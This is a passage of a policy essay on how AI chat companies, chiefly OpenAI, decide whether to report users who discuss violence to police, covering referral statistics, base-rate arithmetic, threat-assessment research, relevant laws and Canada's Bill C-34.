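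The company has also added steps short of calling the police. Since July, it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat if a user seems fixated on hurting someone, and that repeated cases could lead to a temporary suspension (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). A parent may know things that no reviewer can find out from the chat, such as whether a teenager is writing a horror story or has access to a rifle.

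### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI didn't give the number of conversations behind the referrals, the countries involved, the number of arrests or charges, or a figure for any earlier quarter.

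The number of referrals therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI is strict or lax. Its investigators referred half of the serious cases if they examined 400, but only one in 200 if they examined 40,000. The number also doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous.

As evidence of success, OpenAI linked to news reports about a cyberstalking case in Florida and a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Brazilian authorities say the farmer used ChatGPT for two months to talk about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. If the 54 days were continuous, his detention began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter started.

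His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it is a serious flaw, because the police lacked context that OpenAI's reviewer had. The replies might show that the man was using ChatGPT to write fiction, or that he was repeating an idea ChatGPT had introduced.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It hasn't committed to publishing outcomes or the number of cases reviewed.

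### A hundred attackers among 100 million users

Those missing numbers matter because even a very accurate classifier can flag far more innocent people than attackers. Suppose a chat service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and its classifier detects 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,000 flagged users would be planning an attack.

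Suppose reviewers read the surrounding conversations and refer 90% of the attackers and 2% of the innocent people to investigators. The investigators then look for further evidence and keep 90% of the attackers referred to them and 5% of the innocent people.

| After this stage | Attackers left | Innocent people left | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
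| Review of the conversation | 89 | 2,000 | 4% |
| In-depth investigation | 80 | 100 | 44% |

The company would report about 180 people, nearly half of them attackers. These rates are generous, and reviewers who saw only what the classifier saw would have little chance of achieving them. Even so, the company would fail to report 19 attackers it had flagged. If one of them killed someone, the public would learn that the company had flagged the account, and in many cases that a person had read the chats, but that nobody had called the police.

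### Making a threat and posing one

Some professionals use threat assessment, which researchers working with the US Secret Service developed in the 1990s, to judge whether a person poses a threat rather than just whether they have made one. Many people who make threats never intend to hurt anyone, and some people prepare an attack without ever making a threat.

Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, prominent Americans. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. The Secret Service and the US Department of Education later examined 37 school attacks. About one in six attackers had threatened the target beforehand, but in about four out of five attacks, at least one other person knew that the attacker was considering or planning something.

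A monitor that looks for threatening language will therefore flag some of the wrong people, such as the 13-year-old arrested over a joke to her classmates, and may miss someone who politely asks which doors a school locks during lessons. Chat logs could still be useful, because a user may tell a chatbot what he would never write to his target. But a friend who hears the same thing may also know that he has stopped coming to school and has given away his belongings, which the logs may not show.

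Threat assessors gather such facts before they reach a judgement. They try to find out whether the person has a grievance, can get a weapon, has studied or rehearsed an attack, or has recently suffered a loss. They also look for things that might hold him back, such as a job he likes or a relative he trusts. They learn much of this by talking to him and the people around him.

Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia tested this kind of method in schools on 188 threats by students. Staff resolved about 70% as "transient", meaning that the student had been joking or angry and could put things right with an explanation or apology. An AI company that had only the wording of the threats, and no way to talk to the students, would have had to guess which ones were transient.

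The Secret Service studies looked back at known attackers, so they show how attackers behaved but not how many harmless people behave the same way. Many harmless teenagers, for example, have a grievance and a friend who worries about them. An investigator can use the findings to decide what to ask, but not to calculate from the answers how likely an attack is.

### What the law requires and permits

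A threat typed only to a chatbot is rarely a crime, because no person receives it and is frightened by it. So a company that calls the police is usually reporting a risk rather than a crime, and few laws require it to. In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a commentary for a Minnesota law journal, Van Dort concludes that OpenAI broke no Canadian law in the Tumbler Ridge case and would have broken no American law if the events had happened in the US.

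| Law | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8) | A provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | Permits disclosure to the authorities |
| Canada's federal privacy law, PIPEDA | An emergency | Permits disclosure |
| US law on child exploitation material | A provider has actual knowledge of the material | Requires a report to a national tipline |
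| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | A hosting service has information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety | Requires a prompt report to the authorities |
| *Tarasoff* (California, 1976) | A therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone | Requires reasonable care to protect the intended victim |
| Canada's Bill C-34, as introduced | A chatbot user expresses an intention to kill or seriously harm someone | Would require the chatbot to interrupt and direct the user to human crisis help |

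OpenAI's policy on releasing user data closely follows what American law permits. When the authorities ask for data without a warrant or similar legal order, OpenAI (2026) releases it only if the company honestly believes that someone could die or be badly hurt and that the data is needed to prevent this.

Article 18 has a lower threshold, since suspicion is enough. It also covers crimes that haven't happened yet but are likely to. But the duty applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request, and it's debatable whether a chatbot is one.

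The *Tarasoff* case is the nearest precedent for a duty to act on what someone says in confidence. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist's duty to protect the intended victim can outweigh a patient's confidentiality.

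A therapist's duty to warn is a weak model for an AI company's. A therapist has met the patient, can ask him questions, and belongs to a profession whose standards a court can apply, whereas no profession has an established standard for predicting violence from chat logs. Lee notes in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company owes a duty to warn in such a case. Telling the police also may not be enough. In *Tarasoff*, the officers who met Poddar lacked the facts or the skill to see that he was dangerous.

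### What Canada has proposed

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. British Columbia had asked for AI companies to be required to report violent content to the police, but the bill doesn't require this (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said that the responsible minister, Marc Miller, wanted to deal with reporting in guidelines. In early December the bill was still before a House of Commons committee (MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026)).

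The bill would require a chatbot to break off a conversation in which a user says he intends to kill or seriously injure someone. Sookman (2026), a Canadian technology lawyer, explains that the chatbot must then direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a person is available to talk to him at that moment. This suits cases where the company is unsure what the user intends. An interruption delays someone who is joking by only a few seconds, so the company can justify it on much weaker evidence than a call to the police. The warehouse worker might talk to the counsellor, who can ask him about the petrol, but a person determined to attack can close the window.

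Each company would also have to publish a safety plan that describes any procedure it has for alerting the police and includes figures on how often it uses that procedure, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. Outsiders could then compare companies' rules and referral rates, but they couldn't tell from this information alone which referrals were justified.

### The case for reporting more

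Supporters of mandatory reporting distrust the companies' incentives. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". Ujjal Dosanjh, a former attorney general of British Columbia, wants the province to pass its own reporting law, and Lee thinks passing one would be quicker than waiting years for a court to rule on OpenAI's silence.

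Van Dort's proposal is more detailed and is modeled on the American child-protection tipline. Companies would have to report serious threats to a central body, which would decide whether to involve the police. This would move the decision from executives worried about publicity to experts trained to assess threats, though the experts would need access to facts beyond the chat.

The approach used to report child abuse images may not work well for threats of violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the child-protection tipline in the first half of 2026. If police referrals over violence ran at the third-quarter rate, there were several hundred tipline reports for each referral. An abusive image is generally illegal whatever the sender intended, so a reviewer can usually recognise it from the image alone. But whether a message such as "I'll burn that place down"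 deserves a report depends on facts about the person who typed it.

A reporting duty can also create bad incentives. If the law requires companies to report what they know about but not to look for it, as the American child-protection law does, a company can reduce its obligations by monitoring less. If the law punishes companies for failing to report but never for reporting mistakenly, a company that does monitor will send the authorities anything doubtful.

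The argument from consequences is stronger. Suppose an attack does 10,000 times as much harm as a police visit to an innocent person, and a visit prevents one attack in five. Reporting a user is then worthwhile if the chance that he is an attacker is above about 0.05%. In the example, the chance is 0.1% for users whose flags haven't been reviewed, so the company should apparently report all 100,000 of them.

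But police who received 100,000 tips could give each one little attention. If hurried visits prevented only one attack in 100, the threshold would rise to about 1%. If innocent people also risked long detention, so that the average report did them 20 times as much harm, the threshold would rise to about 17%. The right threshold depends heavily on how the police respond, which an AI company doesn't control and may never learn. A company can be right to report somebody who is probably harmless if trained officers have time for a calm conversation, but it needs much better evidence if a tip is likely to bring an armed raid.

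### The case for reporting less

OpenAI has warned that police could turn up to investigate people who may have broken no law. Van Dort accepts that such a visit can startle someone and escalate into serious harm, and thinks expert screening would reduce the risk but not remove it.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that the cause of an atrocity is often unclear. He worries that strict regulation would make chatbots less useful to the people who need them, and he sees the lawsuits as an attempt to regulate speech. He could hold these views and still accept that a company should sometimes call the police voluntarily.

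The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, which a Canadian civil-liberties group republished, warns that the bill would make people censor themselves and would expose their conversations to the police. It points out that the bill doesn't define which crisis service is appropriate, and suggests that the RCMP could count as one. The concern about vagueness is fair, but Sookman reads the bill as requiring the chatbot to direct the user to help, not to send his conversation to anyone.

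Self-censorship could also make people less safe. Justice William Clark argued in his *Tarasoff* dissent that patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment and that violence would increase. An angry man who might have calmed down while talking to a chatbot may keep his thoughts to himself if he expects to be reported. Someone with a real plan can switch to an AI model that runs on his own computer, where no company reads the chats. Nobody has measured how often either happens, so this is a reason to lower the threshold cautiously and watch how users respond, rather than leave it unchanged.

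### Why one miss can't set the threshold

OpenAI says the rule it adopted after Tumbler Ridge would have led it to report Van Rootselaar to the police. A rule of reporting every user who mentions a gun would have done the same, so this isn't enough to show which rule is better. OpenAI also needs to know how many other accounts looked like hers in June 2025 and what became of the people behind them.

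If ten accounts looked like hers, a rule broad enough to include her would also have sent the police to nine other people, which almost anyone would accept. If 10,000 did, the rule would have sent them to 9,999 others, and the RCMP might have treated the tip about her as one more false alarm. The shooting would have been just as terrible in either case, so we can't tell from it whether the real number was closer to ten or 10,000.

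A known miss also gets far more attention than a mistaken report. Tumbler Ridge was national news in Canada, but a man questioned by police over a bad joke is unlikely to tell a newspaper. A company that adjusts its rule after each public disaster will therefore keep lowering the threshold, even if mistaken reports are already doing more harm than misses. Nor does a long period without a public miss show that the threshold is low enough. Attacks are rare, so OpenAI might have gone years without a public miss even with a threshold that was far too high.

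OpenAI could collect much better evidence from its own records. It could have reviewers apply the new criteria to every account it banned for violence in 2025, without telling them which one was Van Rootselaar's, and count how many they would refer. It could ask the police what they found after each of the 200 referrals. It could also have threat-assessment experts re-examine a random sample of the cases its investigators closed without a referral. The experts wouldn't learn what most of those users intended, but they could estimate how many people the police would have to visit to reach one who was preparing an attack.
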